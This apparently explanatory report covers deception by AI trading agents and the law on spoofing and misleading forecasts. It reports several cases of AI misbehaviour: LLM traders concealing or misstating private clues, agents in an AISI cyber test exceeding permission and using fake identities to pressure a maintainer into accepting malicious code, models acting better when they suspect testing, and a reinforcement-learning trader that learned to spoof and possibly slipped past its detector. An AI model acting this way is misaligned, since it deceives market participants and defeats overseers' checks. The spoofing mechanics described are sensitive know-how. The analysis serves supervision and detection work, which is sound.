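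Few firms had yet given agents much freedom. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes a survey published in October by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator. Of the full-survey respondents, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled, about 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These figures cover financial firms' use of agents in general, so the share with autonomous trading agents could be even smaller.

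Those numbers could change quickly. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England told Parliament's Treasury Committee that risks were likely to increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms planned to use more advanced AI. The Bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are now running simulations of AI portfolio managers. The project, called Logos, could help check Dou and colleagues' results.

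### When language models choose what to tell other traders

Byrd's trader could choose only a mood, and the planning speculators couldn't speak at all. LLM agents can decide what to reveal, leave out or make up. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) gave them these choices in a prediction market.

Each market had three traders and a contract that paid $1 or nothing. Each trader received private clues, and the three sets of clues together revealed the answer. In some markets, the traders could post public comments. They also wrote notes that only they could read later, which gave Galanis something close to a record of their private views. The first wave covered 1,772 markets and eight models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

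Galanis compared the private notes with the public comments in three ways: how similar their meaning was, how much longer the notes were, and how much of a trader's private clue its comments revealed, as judged by another AI. In 99% of markets, the agents held back information on average.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds. A comment can be shorter than the notes behind it simply because notes are usually longer than comments. Even the measure that Galanis calls deception depends on how much a comment reveals, so it can't clearly distinguish a false statement from silence. A trader who keeps a valuable clue private isn't necessarily misleading anyone, and most human traders would do the same.

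Galanis told some agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only and others to consider all the rounds in which they would trade. The two groups behaved much the same. If the second group had understood that a secret is worth more when there are more chances to use it, they would probably have concealed more at first.

The timing of the agents' comments seems less strategic than it first looked. The agents revealed little early on but became more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Because the markets lasted three, six or nine rounds, the agents seemed to be waiting until the final round, when honesty could no longer reduce their profits. But the same pattern appeared when Galanis looked only at nine-round markets, where being more truthful in round 3 gives away information that the agent could still use.

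The traders also took turns in a fixed order. In a six-round market, the first trader's last turn was round 4, so it could have revealed everything it knew then without giving up later profits, but it didn't. Galanis concludes that the agents couldn't plan ahead and were imitating what people do near the end of a game. Rounds 3, 6 and 9 appear to have been the third trader's turns, so that trader's place in the order may explain part of the pattern.

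One change did make the agents less open. When Galanis gave a new set of agents a summary of the earlier results, including what had affected traders' profits, the gap between their notes and their comments widened, and they scored higher on the deception measure. Nobody had retrained these models or told them to lie. A developer who adds "lessons from past trades" to an agent's prompt could therefore unintentionally change how honestly it communicates.

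Allowing comments did not significantly affect the markets' accuracy, so any deception did no measurable damage to prices. This fits the theory, which predicts that fully rational traders in these markets would work out the answer from one another's trades, whatever they said in the comments.

For an investigator, the most valuable part of the experiment may be the private notes, which let Galanis compare what an agent believed with what it told others. Byrd couldn't do this. But the conclusion that agents can't plan is probably already out of date. Most of the eight models were small or old even in January 2026, when the first wave ran. In April, three stronger models combined their clues better in all but the hardest puzzle, and more capable models have appeared since.

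### Planned deception outside markets

The clearest recent evidence that LLM agents can deceive outsiders to complete a task comes from computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. On 28 July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and found that agents had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission.

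*AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving the code. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the AI Security Institute (AISI) reviewed 122 runs across seven models. AISI says the most serious attempt, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, did no harm.

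The agent used fake identities, without being asked to, to try to change the mind of a person who stood in the way of its goal. This is closer to planned deception than anything in Byrd's experiment. The method would also suit a market, where one operator could pose as several independent forecasters.

The incident doesn't show how often a trading agent would do something similar. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet, fewer safety filters than usual and a task that involved attacking computers. A trading agent would normally have a narrower task and more restrictions, though it might have a stronger financial reason to deceive.

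AISI later replayed the scenario to find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. A compliance officer therefore shouldn't rely much on an agent's claim that it would never mislead its readers.

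Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. The improvement may be partly real, but it may also come from models behaving better when they suspect a test, and the replays alone can't show how much.

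## Recognising false signals sent through orders

Judges and juries have far more experience with traders who mislead others through their orders than with AI agents that do so through forecasts. Both kinds of case raise much the same question of whether the sender meant what others took the signal to mean. Some defendants used programs, so their cases also show which records might help an investigator judge an AI agent.

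### How an order can mislead

An exchange's order book lists outstanding orders, which are offers to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price. A trader can usually cancel an order at any time before someone trades with it. The best bid is the highest price a buyer in the book will pay, and the best ask is the lowest price a seller will accept.

Traders read the book as a forecast of the next few seconds or minutes. A common measure is the imbalance, which *Endogenous Formation of Limit Order Books* (2016) defines as:

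imbalance = quantity at the best bid ÷ quantity at the best ask − 1

Suppose buyers want 600 shares at the best bid and sellers offer 400 at the best ask. The imbalance is 0.5, which suggests the price will rise. If someone adds a buy order for 400 more shares, planning to cancel it, the imbalance rises to 1.5, although real demand hasn't changed. In the paper's model, traders respond to an extra buy order by moving their own orders to higher prices. Others can take these higher orders as a further sign of demand.

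Nobody in this example has made a false statement. Two traders used that defence in *United States v. Vorley*, but the judge in the Northern District of Illinois rejected it because wire fraud doesn't require an explicit lie. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Chicago, where the largest US futures exchange is based, took the same view in *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025). It described the deception as a gap between the "public perception of the intent to trade and the private intent to cancel". The gap between a published forecast and a private estimate is similar.

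### Spoofing and ordinary cancellation

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 prohibits spoofing, which is placing an order to buy or sell while intending to cancel it before anyone trades with it. The ban covers exchanges that the CFTC supervises, including Kalshi. For company shares, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) relies on broader laws against fraud and manipulation.

Cancelling orders is normal, especially for market makers, who earn money by offering to buy and sell at the same time. *Get Real* (2019) describes a simulated market maker that cancels its orders every ten seconds and posts new ones. If it posts one buy order and one sell order each time, it places 4,680 orders in a 6.5-hour trading day. If 100 of them trade, it has cancelled about 98% of its orders without misleading anyone.

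Whether a cancelled order counts as spoofing depends on the trader's intent when placing it. A market maker who withdraws a bid after bad news was willing to buy until the news arrived, while a spoofer hopes from the start that nobody will accept the order. Prosecutors don't have to show that the price moved.

The defendants in the 2025 case argued that they had planned to cancel their large orders only if their genuine orders on the other side of the book traded first. The judges weren't persuaded, because waiting for the genuine order to trade is "the whole point of spoofing". A compliance officer can't clear a program just because its code would leave a large order in the book under some condition.

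### Michael Coscia and the program built to cancel

Michael Coscia, a futures trader, commissioned two programs that made him $1.4 million in about ten weeks in 2011. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017).

Coscia's programs placed small orders on one side of the book and large ones on the other. Their designer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had wanted something that acted "like a decoy". The programs withdrew the large orders when they were at risk of being filled, but left the small ones in place. When investigators asked Coscia why the programs treated the orders differently, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

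His trading record matched the design:

| Exchange | Small orders that traded | Large orders that traded |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Intercontinental Exchange | about 52% | 0.5% |

Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing measurable set him apart. He placed 24,814 large orders and 6,782 small ones on the Intercontinental Exchange, and about 88% of the total never traded, so a supervisor who looked only at his overall cancellation rate would have had no reason to single him out. The contrast between his large and small orders was much more revealing. A compliance director at the exchange testified that no other trader examined in that period showed the same contrast.

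He also withdrew large orders unusually fast. Only 0.57% of them stayed in the order book for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. The appeals court accepted that no single piece of this evidence necessarily proved spoofing, but found that the evidence as a whole was enough.

An agent that learned the same behaviour through trial and error would leave similar trading records, but there would be no programmer like Jeremiah Park to explain what its owner had asked for.

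### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then recovered most of the fall within about half an hour. At the lowest point of this "flash crash", the Dow Jones index was down about 9% on the day. In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao with spoofing S&P 500 futures on that day and many others. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and admitted making at least $12.8 million.

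The plea settled what Sarao had intended, but not whether he helped cause the crash. The CFTC said that his orders at times made up as much as 29% of the sell side of the book that day and contributed to the imbalance. But the official inquiry in 2010 had focused mostly on a large investor's automated sale of about $4.1 billion of the same futures, and its report didn't mention Sarao. He had also used his program on many other days without a crash.

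Both explanations could be partly right, because a large sale may push prices down further when false orders have already made other traders pessimistic. The case shows the risk of judging a signal by what happened next. Even if an investigator proves that an agent published a misleading forecast, the forecast may have caused little of the price move that followed.

Prosecutors also charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for Sarao. The judge acquitted him of conspiracy in 2019, the jury couldn't agree on the other charges, and prosecutors dropped the case. Like Park, Thakkar had built a tool for a spoofer, but that didn't prove he shared the spoofer's intent.

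### JPMorgan's missed warnings

Spoofing can also go on for years inside a large firm with its own compliance department. The CFTC (2020) found that JPMorgan traders had placed hundreds of thousands of false orders in precious metals and US Treasury futures between 2008 and 2016. The bank agreed to pay $920.2 million, made up of $436.4 million in penalties, $311.7 million in compensation for victims and $172.0 million in surrendered profits. It also admitted wrongdoing, according to *JP Morgan will pay record settlement to resolve ‘spoofing’ case* (Schoenberg and Robinson, 2020).

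The bank's surveillance systems had produced alerts, the exchange and the CFTC had made inquiries, and one of the bank's traders had alleged misconduct. The CFTC found that the bank's futures brokerage failed to investigate adequately and stop the trading. Better detection software might have made little difference if nobody followed up its alerts.

In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit upheld the convictions of several defendants, including Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak, two of the bank's precious metals traders. Smith and Nowak had entered their orders by hand, so prosecutors had no program to examine. In 100 episodes that the prosecution presented, 79.11% of the contracts in Smith's genuine orders traded, compared with 0.18% of those in his false orders. The figures for Nowak were 90.11% and 0.22%.

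The two men's wider trading showed the same pattern as the episodes presented at trial, which matters because prosecutors will tend to present episodes that look suspicious. Three former colleagues who had admitted spoofing also testified against them. One recalled Nowak coaching him before a compliance review: "Remember, every order we placed, we intended to trade." Chat messages showed which trades the two men really wanted while they were placing and cancelling large orders on the other side of the market.

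A third trader, Christopher Jordan, swore in 2010 that he had never placed an order he didn't intend to execute. Eight years later, he told an FBI agent that he had placed such orders to mislead the market and "outperform the algorithms". The trading at issue ended by August 2010, before Dodd-Frank's ban on spoofing took effect in July 2011, and prosecutors relied on the wire fraud law instead. The court held that he could be guilty even if he hadn't known that spoofing was wrong.

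### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The CFTC has since narrowed its enforcement programme, but spoofing remains a priority. In March 2026 its new enforcement director, David Miller, said that "the era of regulation by enforcement is over" and listed five areas his staff would focus on. Paul Hastings' *CFTC's New Director of Enforcement Discusses Priorities* reports that one of them is market abuse, including spoofing.

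The CFTC's recent settlements have been small. In September 2025, the trader Brett Falloon and his firm agreed to pay $200,000, and Falloon accepted a 12-month trading ban. The CFTC alleged that his false orders contained five times as many contracts as his genuine ones (Banares, 2025, *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*).

Sidney Lebental, the head of a trading desk at a global bank, agreed to the same penalty in May 2026 without admitting or denying the findings. His trading ban lasts one month, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026). The law firm Orrick (2026) says he allegedly placed false orders mainly in one Treasury bond contract to help his positions in related futures and in the bonds themselves. Like the agent with contracts on a second exchange, he could have lost money in the market where he sent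 the signal and still profited overall.

In June 2026, the SEC and the Justice Department brought a case against Mingran Wang, a day trader in California. The SEC (2026) alleged that he had manipulated more than 150 thinly traded securities that represent shares in foreign companies. He pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and agreed to forfeit more than $1.3 million. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, he spoofed over 3,000 times, so he made an average of only about $430 each time.

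A single order makes up more of the visible demand in a quiet market, which probably explains why he chose these securities. But *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) cites evidence that spoofing is more likely when trading is heavy.

Mingran Wang placed his false orders through one broker and his real trades through another, so neither broker's records showed the full pattern. Investigators also found notes on his computer about hiding the scheme and what he might say if they caught him. An AI agent's reasoning could be just as useful to an investigator, provided the operator saved it and it reflected how the agent made its decisions.

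### Who falls for a false order

Court cases rarely show how a market would have behaved without the false orders, but a simulation can run the same market with and without them. The computer scientists Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman did this in 2017 with two kinds of trader. One kind ignored the order book, and the other used it to estimate which prices other traders were likely to accept.

*Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019) describes how the second kind decides. For each possible bid, it multiplies its gain from a trade at that price by its estimate of the chance that someone will accept. Suppose a share is worth $21 to a buyer that thinks a bid of $20.00 has a 50% chance of success and a bid of $20.20 has a 60% chance. The expected gains are 50 cents and 48 cents, so the buyer bids $20.00.

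False buy orders then make the competition look stronger, and the buyer lowers its estimates to 40% and 55%. The expected gains become 40 cents and 44 cents, so it raises its bid to $20.20, even though it still thinks the share is worth $21. Similarly, people can buy without believing a forecast themselves, because they expect others to believe it. An investigator who asks only whether readers believed the forecast would miss these buyers.

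Wang and Wellman found that spoofing could move prices when some traders learned from the order book. False orders did not influence traders who ignored the book. Fewer traders chose to use the book when a spoofer was present, but in most of the simulated markets some still did, because the information remained valuable. Spoofing also generally reduced the traders' combined gains.

In 2020, Wang and Wellman trained one program to make false orders resemble a market maker's and another to tell the two apart. The disguised orders were harder to detect, but they moved prices less. This is encouraging for supervisors, because a manipulator may have to give up some influence to stay hidden. Small distortions across many markets remain a threat, however, because each needs only a little influence.

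### A trader that discovered spoofing

A program can learn to spoof without being taught. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) used reinforcement learning to study what encourages traders to spoof. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a trader rewarded only for profit, less a small transaction cost, would discover spoofing on its own.

Byrd's trader used Q-learning, the payoff-table method in Dou and colleagues' first simulations. It shared a market with 1,010 other programs, ten of which were high-frequency traders that predicted prices from the order book. A version of the trader that could place and cancel orders freely learned to spoof those ten traders. Another version couldn't spoof because it couldn't cancel orders.

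Byrd then tried to discourage this with a detector, a neural network that scored the trader's last 20 actions from 0 (ordinary) to 1 (spoofing). In one version, the score reduced the reward for a profitable trade:

reward = profit × (1 − detector score)

A $100 profit with a score of 0.75 therefore earned a reward of only $25. In the other version, the score made the trader less likely to choose suspicious actions in the first place. These are the average results per trading day:

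| Version of the trader | Its profit | Detector score | Result for the traders reading the book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to cancel orders | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Free to cancel orders | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Detector reduced its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |
| Detector influenced its choices | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |

Byrd concludes that the detector let the trader earn a good profit without learning to spoof, but the results in the table leave room for doubt. The two guided traders made about 50 times as much as the one that couldn't cancel orders, and the traders reading the order book lost nearly 50 times as much to the market. If the guided traders had simply spoofed less often, in proportion to their scores, spoofing would have earned them roughly $3,500 to $5,900 a day, far less than the about $20,000 they made.

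The rest could be honest profit, since a trader that can cancel and replace orders has more ways to make money. But it could also come from deception that the detector didn't recognise. The detector was trained on variations of a single hand-written spoofing program, and Byrd used its score both to train the traders and to evaluate them. He acknowledges that this kind of guidance can only discourage behaviour that the detector recognises. A second detector, trained on different examples and not used to train the traders, would give a fairer test.

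Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if spoofing is rare. In tests, Byrd's chosen detector missed only one of about 17,000 spoofing sequences and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others. If one sequence in 100,000 on a real exchange were spoofing, a million sequences would produce about 10 correct alerts and 71 false ones at those error rates. Byrd also lists no dedicated market maker among the traders in the market, the kind of honest trader whose constant cancellations a detector might most easily mistake for spoofing.

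Some newer detectors don't need labelled examples of manipulation. *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) describes one that learned to compress and reconstruct data from the Thai market. It treated data it reconstructed badly as suspicious, and did better than a rival method at finding pump-and-dump schemes. This approach might detect a trick that an AI agent invented, but it could also flag honest trading on an unusual day.

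### What carries over to published forecasts

An agent might exaggerate forecasts that help its positions and publish its true estimates the rest of the time. Ordinary error wouldn't easily explain that pattern, just as ordinary caution didn't explain why Coscia protected only his large orders. Instructions, chats and private notes can also show what a forecaster wanted readers to believe.

Lying through orders carries a risk that lying in words doesn't, because someone may accept the order. Coscia's large orders sometimes put up to $50 million at risk, and a colleague saw Smith throw his glasses at the screen when one of his false orders traded. Byrd's unguided trader suffered rare but enormous losses, probably for the same reason. A forecaster who publishes 60% while believing 42% doesn't have to trade at either price, and may lose only some of its readers' trust if they ignore the forecast.

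Orders also leave better evidence than forecasts. An exchange records the price, quantity, time and account for each order, so an investigator can reconstruct the order book as other traders saw it. A forecaster can publish under a false name, delete a post or send it to a private group. A forecast may also be more ambiguous than an order to buy 400 shares at $20, since "this share looks cheap" could refer to the next hour or the next ten years.

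A spoofer also has to cancel the false order before someone accepts it, and the exchange records the cancellation. A forecaster never has to withdraw a false forecast, even if the event doesn't happen, because events honestly forecast at 60% also fail to happen 40% of the time.

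## Deciding whether a published forecast breaks the law

Publishing a forecast that turns out to be wrong isn't illegal. To decide whether a forecaster broke the law, a supervisor has to work out which market the forecast could move, what the forecaster said, what it left out, how it traded, and whether readers would have cared. The answer also depends on what the forecaster knew or intended, which the next section covers.

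### Which market the forecast could move

The market determines which rules apply. These are the main ones:

| Law | Market | What a forecaster may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 10b-5 (US) | Shares, bonds and other securities | Make false or misleading statements about important facts, or use a scheme to defraud, in connection with a purchase or sale |
| Section 9(a)(4), Securities Exchange Act (US) | Securities other than government bonds | Mislead people to get them to trade a security, while buying or selling it |
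| CFTC Rule 180.1 (US) | Futures, swaps and commodities | Much the same as under Rule 10b-5, including failed attempts |
| Market Abuse Regulation, Article 12 (EU) | Financial instruments traded on European venues | Spread misleading information, or profit from the effect of an opinion while hiding a position |
| Financial Services Act 2012, section 89 (UK) | Most investments | Mislead people, or dishonestly conceal important facts, to influence their investments |

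A forecaster can break Rule 10b-5 without trading, because a reader's trade can count as the purchase or sale the rule requires. Section 9(a)(4) is a closer fit for an agent that holds a position, but it also requires proof that the agent wanted others to trade. The rest of section 9(a) mostly covers manipulation through trading.

Rule 180.1, which the CFTC modelled on Rule 10b-5, covers contracts on exchanges such as Kalshi. Because the rule also prohibits attempted manipulation, an agent could break it with a forecast that everyone ignored.

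One forecast can fall under several of these rules. A low forecast of Verizon's revenue could move both Verizon's shares and a prediction market contract on that revenue. A contract tied to a single company's finances may count as a security-based swap, which the SEC, not the CFTC, regulates. So a supervisor should list every market where the agent could have profited, not just the one its forecast was about.

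The EU regulation applies to forecasters anywhere if the instrument trades in Europe. It probably doesn't cover a contract that trades only on Kalshi, and some European countries treat such contracts as gambling. The UK kept its own version of the regulation after leaving the EU, so the Financial Conduct Authority can fine a forecaster for much the same conduct. Section 89 creates a separate criminal offence with a maximum sentence of ten years.

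### When a forecast counts as false

A forecast can be false on the day it appears, even though nobody can yet check it against the outcome. The leading US case is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council*, decided by the Supreme Court in 2015. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were legal. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug makers, and investors sued.

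The Court held that an opinion is false if the speaker doesn't hold it, but that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. An agent that publishes a 60% chance of a rate cut while using 42% to size its own bets risks making a false statement under this test, whether or not the cut happens.

An opinion can also contain a false fact. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its televisions have the best picture because it uses a patented technology its competitors lack. If the competitors have the same technology, the company has misstated a fact. An agent that publishes "60%, based on our survey of 200 economists" has also made a false statement if there was no survey, even if 60% is its private estimate.

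A sincere opinion can also mislead if the speaker leaves out how little basis it has. Someone who says "we believe our conduct is lawful" implies that they have looked into it, perhaps by asking a lawyer. An AI forecaster that advertises thorough research similarly implies that it researched each forecast. Readers would want to know if its search tool failed and it produced an estimate without reading any recent news.

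The Court limited this last rule. Readers know that opinions involve weighing facts on both sides, so a speaker doesn't have to mention every fact that points the other way. An agent can publish 60% without listing all the reasons a rate cut might not happen.

The decision may also protect a liar who happens to be right. Suppose an agent expects a company to report revenue of $34.3 billion but publishes a forecast of $34.8 billion to raise the share price, and the company then reports $34.8 billion. The Court suggested that such a rare accident wouldn't create liability under the law in that case. This defence is harder to use when the forecast is a probability, because a rate cut wouldn't show that a forecast of 60% was right and one of 42% was wrong.

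*Omnicare* concerned documents that companies file when they sell securities. Federal appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to Rule 10b-5. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, did so in 2017. US law protects companies from some private lawsuits over their own forecasts if the forecasts include meaningful warnings, but this protection doesn't extend to an outside forecaster with a bet on the company.

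### What the forecaster left out

US law has no general rule that people must reveal everything they know. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone doesn't break the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers statements, but a half-truth does. The Court illustrated silence with a child who doesn't tell his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth with a child who tells them only that he had dessert.

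An agent that publishes a forecast and never mentions its trading is closer to staying silent than to telling a half-truth. If it adds "we own this share" but hides its order to sell, it is closer to telling a half-truth. A forecaster can therefore increase its legal risk by disclosing only part of its position. Saying nothing isn't safe either, because prosecutors can argue that the forecast and the trades together formed a scheme to defraud.

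The EU requires more disclosure. Under Article 20 of the Market Abuse Regulation, people who publish investment recommendations must take reasonable care to present them objectively and must disclose their interests. A professional forecaster's opinion about a share's future price can count as a recommendation, even without the word "buy". An interest rate forecast often won't count, because it isn't about a particular security.

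More detailed rules apply to professionals and to people who present themselves as experts. They must label forecasts and price targets clearly, separate facts from estimates, and list their recommendations from the past 12 months. They must also disclose any net position above 0.5% of the company's shares, and whether they gain from a rise or a fall in the share price.

An agent that owns 50,000 shares would cross that threshold only if the company had fewer than 10 million shares. At a larger company, the agent would still have to disclose the holding if readers could reasonably expect it to affect the agent's objectivity.

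### How the forecaster traded

A sincere forecast can be part of a fraud if the forecaster secretly plans to trade against it. The main early case on this practice, called scalping, is *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963). An investment adviser sent a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers. On six occasions in 1960, the adviser bought shares, recommended them as long-term investments, and sold them at a profit within days of the price rising.

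The Supreme Court held that the SEC could force the adviser to disclose this practice without proving that it meant to harm its clients or that they had lost money. The Court reasoned that an adviser that profits from readers' reactions may, even without realising it, favour shares that will jump when it recommends them over shares that are good investments. The same could be true of an agent that learned from its trading profits which forecasts to publish.

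The case relied on a law that makes investment advisers put their clients' interests first. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this law doesn't cover genuine newsletters that give all their readers the same advice. A program that publishes forecasts to the public may therefore have no duty to put its readers' interests first.

Courts have filled much of that gap with Rule 10b-5. In *Zweig v. Hearst* (1979), the Ninth Circuit let investors sue a newspaper columnist who had bought shares at a discount, praised the company in his column and sold some of the shares after the price rose. According to Fenwick's *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* (2026), a federal court in New York held in *SEC v. Gallagher* (2023) that someone who publicly recommends shares takes on a "duty to tell the whole truth". Hiding an existing plan to trade against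 the recommendation makes it misleading.

Other recent cases support the same conclusion. Law360's *Penny Stock Trader Loses Bid For New 'Scalping' Trial* reports that a New York judge upheld a verdict against a trader over a $2.5 million scalping scheme. Bloomberg Law's *Andrew Left Case Maps New Fraud Frontier* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court revived criminal charges against traders accused of misleading people on social media about their own trading.

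In the EU, Article 12 itself treats a forecaster as a manipulator if it takes a position, voices an opinion about the security in the media or online, and then profits from the opinion's effect on the price without having properly disclosed the conflict of interest when it published the opinion. The rule applies even if the opinion is sincere. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the forecaster already planned to sell when it published, which makes this rule much easier to apply to an AI agent than the US rules.

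The EU protects journalism and other expression in the media, but mostly for people who don't profit from what they publish. An agent with a trading position would find it hard to qualify.

### Whether readers would have cared

US law punishes a misleading statement only if it is material. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have thought it significantly changed the total mix of available information. For uncertain events, courts weigh how likely the event is against how much it would matter.

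A forecaster's position can meet this test even when the forecast is sound. Readers may not care that an agent owns ten shares, because a 30-cent rise would earn it only $3. They would probably care that it owns 50,000 and has an order to sell them all as soon as readers start buying.

The wording also matters, because courts often treat vague praise, such as "a fantastic company", as sales talk that no reasonable investor would rely on. AI forecasters tend to publish exact numbers, which are harder to dismiss as sales talk.

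A price move after publication is useful evidence that readers cared. In the trial of the short seller Andrew Left, a former SEC economist told the jury that Left's tweets had affected share prices, according to Law360's *USA v. Left*. Left's lawyer told the reporter Jonathan Stempel that Left's trading wouldn't have affected shares in very large companies. That may be true, but it doesn't fully answer a prosecution that blames the tweets for the price moves.

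Investors who sue for damages have to show that the statement caused their losses, while regulators and prosecutors don't. Mealey's *Judge Mostly Upholds Verdict Against Musk In Stock-Price Manipulation Case* (2026) reports that a judge upheld most of a verdict for Twitter investors over Elon Musk's statements before he took over the company, but threw out the part about one tweet because the investors hadn't shown that it caused a loss.

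Courts have had little reason to decide how a test about reasonable investors applies when the readers are programs, but prosecutors have started to mention programs. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First Superseding Indictment* (2026) accused Left of using words such as "fraud" and "smoking gun" partly to attract trading algorithms that react to news.

### The conviction of Andrew Left

Andrew Left published reports and tweets about shares under the name Citron Research and often discussed them on television. His case is probably the best guide to how US courts would treat an AI forecaster that trades, because he insisted that he believed his forecasts.

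According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California (*Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market*), Left took a position, published a recommendation, and closed the position quickly once the price moved. He often used cheap options that would expire within days. He also placed limit orders, which execute only at a chosen price or better, to close his positions long before the shares reached his published target price.

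In November 2018, Left sent a portfolio manager a message about the chip company Nvidia that began, "Do you want to make some fast money". He asked for an argument that the shares had fallen too far, and suggested taking the best ideas from analysts' notes. Later that morning, he bought options expiring in three days. He then tweeted that Citron was buying Nvidia and that "We see $165 before we see $120."

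Nvidia was trading at about $143.64. Less than two hours later, with the shares at about $150 to $151, Left had sold everything he bought before the tweet and made at least $960,000. The price had risen only about a third of the way to his target. The stock closed at $154 that day and fell to $144 the next.

Selling at $150 doesn't prove that Left disbelieved the $165 target, because a trader can think a share will keep rising and still take a quick profit. But anyone who bought because they read "Citron buys $NVDA" would have wanted to know that Citron had already sold.

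The indictment describes a larger gap in August 2018, when Left published a target of $3.50 for the cannabis company Cronos, 70% below its share price of about $11.50. Days earlier, he had told a hedge fund manager, "cron short we could get 2 bucks". If he meant that the price would fall by $2, he expected a quarter of the drop his target implied.

Prosecutors alleged that he had bet on the price falling, with a position equivalent to about 943,900 shares. He started closing that bet 24 minutes after his first tweet and had reduced it to about 348,900 shares by the end of the day. The $2 message looks like a private estimate, but $2 may have been his forecast for the next few days and $3.50 his forecast for the next year. An AI forecaster could also argue that its conflicting forecasts covered different periods if they don't include a date.

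Some of the other evidence was simpler. After calling one company a fraud, Left said on CNBC that he had closed only a "small size" of his position, though he had closed most of it earlier that day. That was a false statement about a past fact. Prosecutors also alleged that he gave hedge funds advance notice of his reports for a share of their profits, while publicly denying that he shared reports with them beforehand.

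On 1 June 2026, the jury convicted Left of one count of taking part in a securities fraud scheme and 12 counts of securities fraud. It acquitted him of four counts, each about trades in a different company. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Andrew Left*, prosecutors put his profits at $21 million or more, up from at least $16 million when they first charged him.

The scheme count matters for agents that publish many small forecasts. In April, the judge refused to split the count into separate charges because a single scheme can include many misleading statements (Clough, 2026, *Citron Founder Loses Bid To Trim DOJ Fraud Case*). A prosecutor could likewise treat hundreds of slightly exaggerated forecasts as one fraud, even if none of them earned much.

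Left faced up to 25 years in prison, and the judge set sentencing for 31 August. The jurors had filled in an outdated form and found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that wasn't part of the trial. He asked for a mistrial because of the error, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over ‘Unusual’ Courtroom Error* (2026).

### Why believing the forecast wasn't enough

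Left testified for two days. Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question* quotes him telling the jury, "Everything I wrote was what I believed to be true." The Miami Herald reports that, after the verdict, he wrote on X that no one had said he lied.

Fenwick, a law firm, largely supports him on one point. It says the government's case didn't depend on his reports being untrue, and some of the companies he criticised did later attract regulators' attention. The government argued that once he chose to talk about his positions, he had to tell the whole truth about them, including that he planned to close them.

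The indictment also accused him of choosing extreme target prices to attract attention. If the jurors accepted that, they may have decided that some of his forecasts were insincere. The verdict alone doesn't show which argument persuaded them, so it doesn't prove that undisclosed trading plans are always enough for a conviction.

Left had published a disclaimer saying that he might trade at any time. Edwin Dorsey, a newsletter writer who attended most of the trial, said in Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* that prosecutors objected to the word "may" because Left knew he would trade. The Ninth Circuit has accepted a similar argument about companies that warned investors something could go wrong when it already had.

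The distinction between "may" and "will" should be easier to apply to a program than to a person, who can claim not to have decided when to sell. That claim is harder to defend if an agent's code sells every time it publishes a forecast, or if the agent has already placed the order.

Left argued that free-speech protections bar the government from forcing someone who publishes an opinion to reveal how they intend to trade. He called such a requirement compelled speech and said courts should allow it only if it passes the most demanding constitutional test. He also argued that his readers lost no property, because the buyers received their shares and the sellers received their money.

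The trial court rejected both arguments. The First Amendment doesn't protect fraud, and the government replied that nobody had made Left discuss his positions. His property argument also looks weaker since *Kousisis v. United States* (2025). The Supreme Court held there that prosecutors can prove wire fraud without showing that the defendant meant to cause a financial loss, though it was interpreting a different fraud law.

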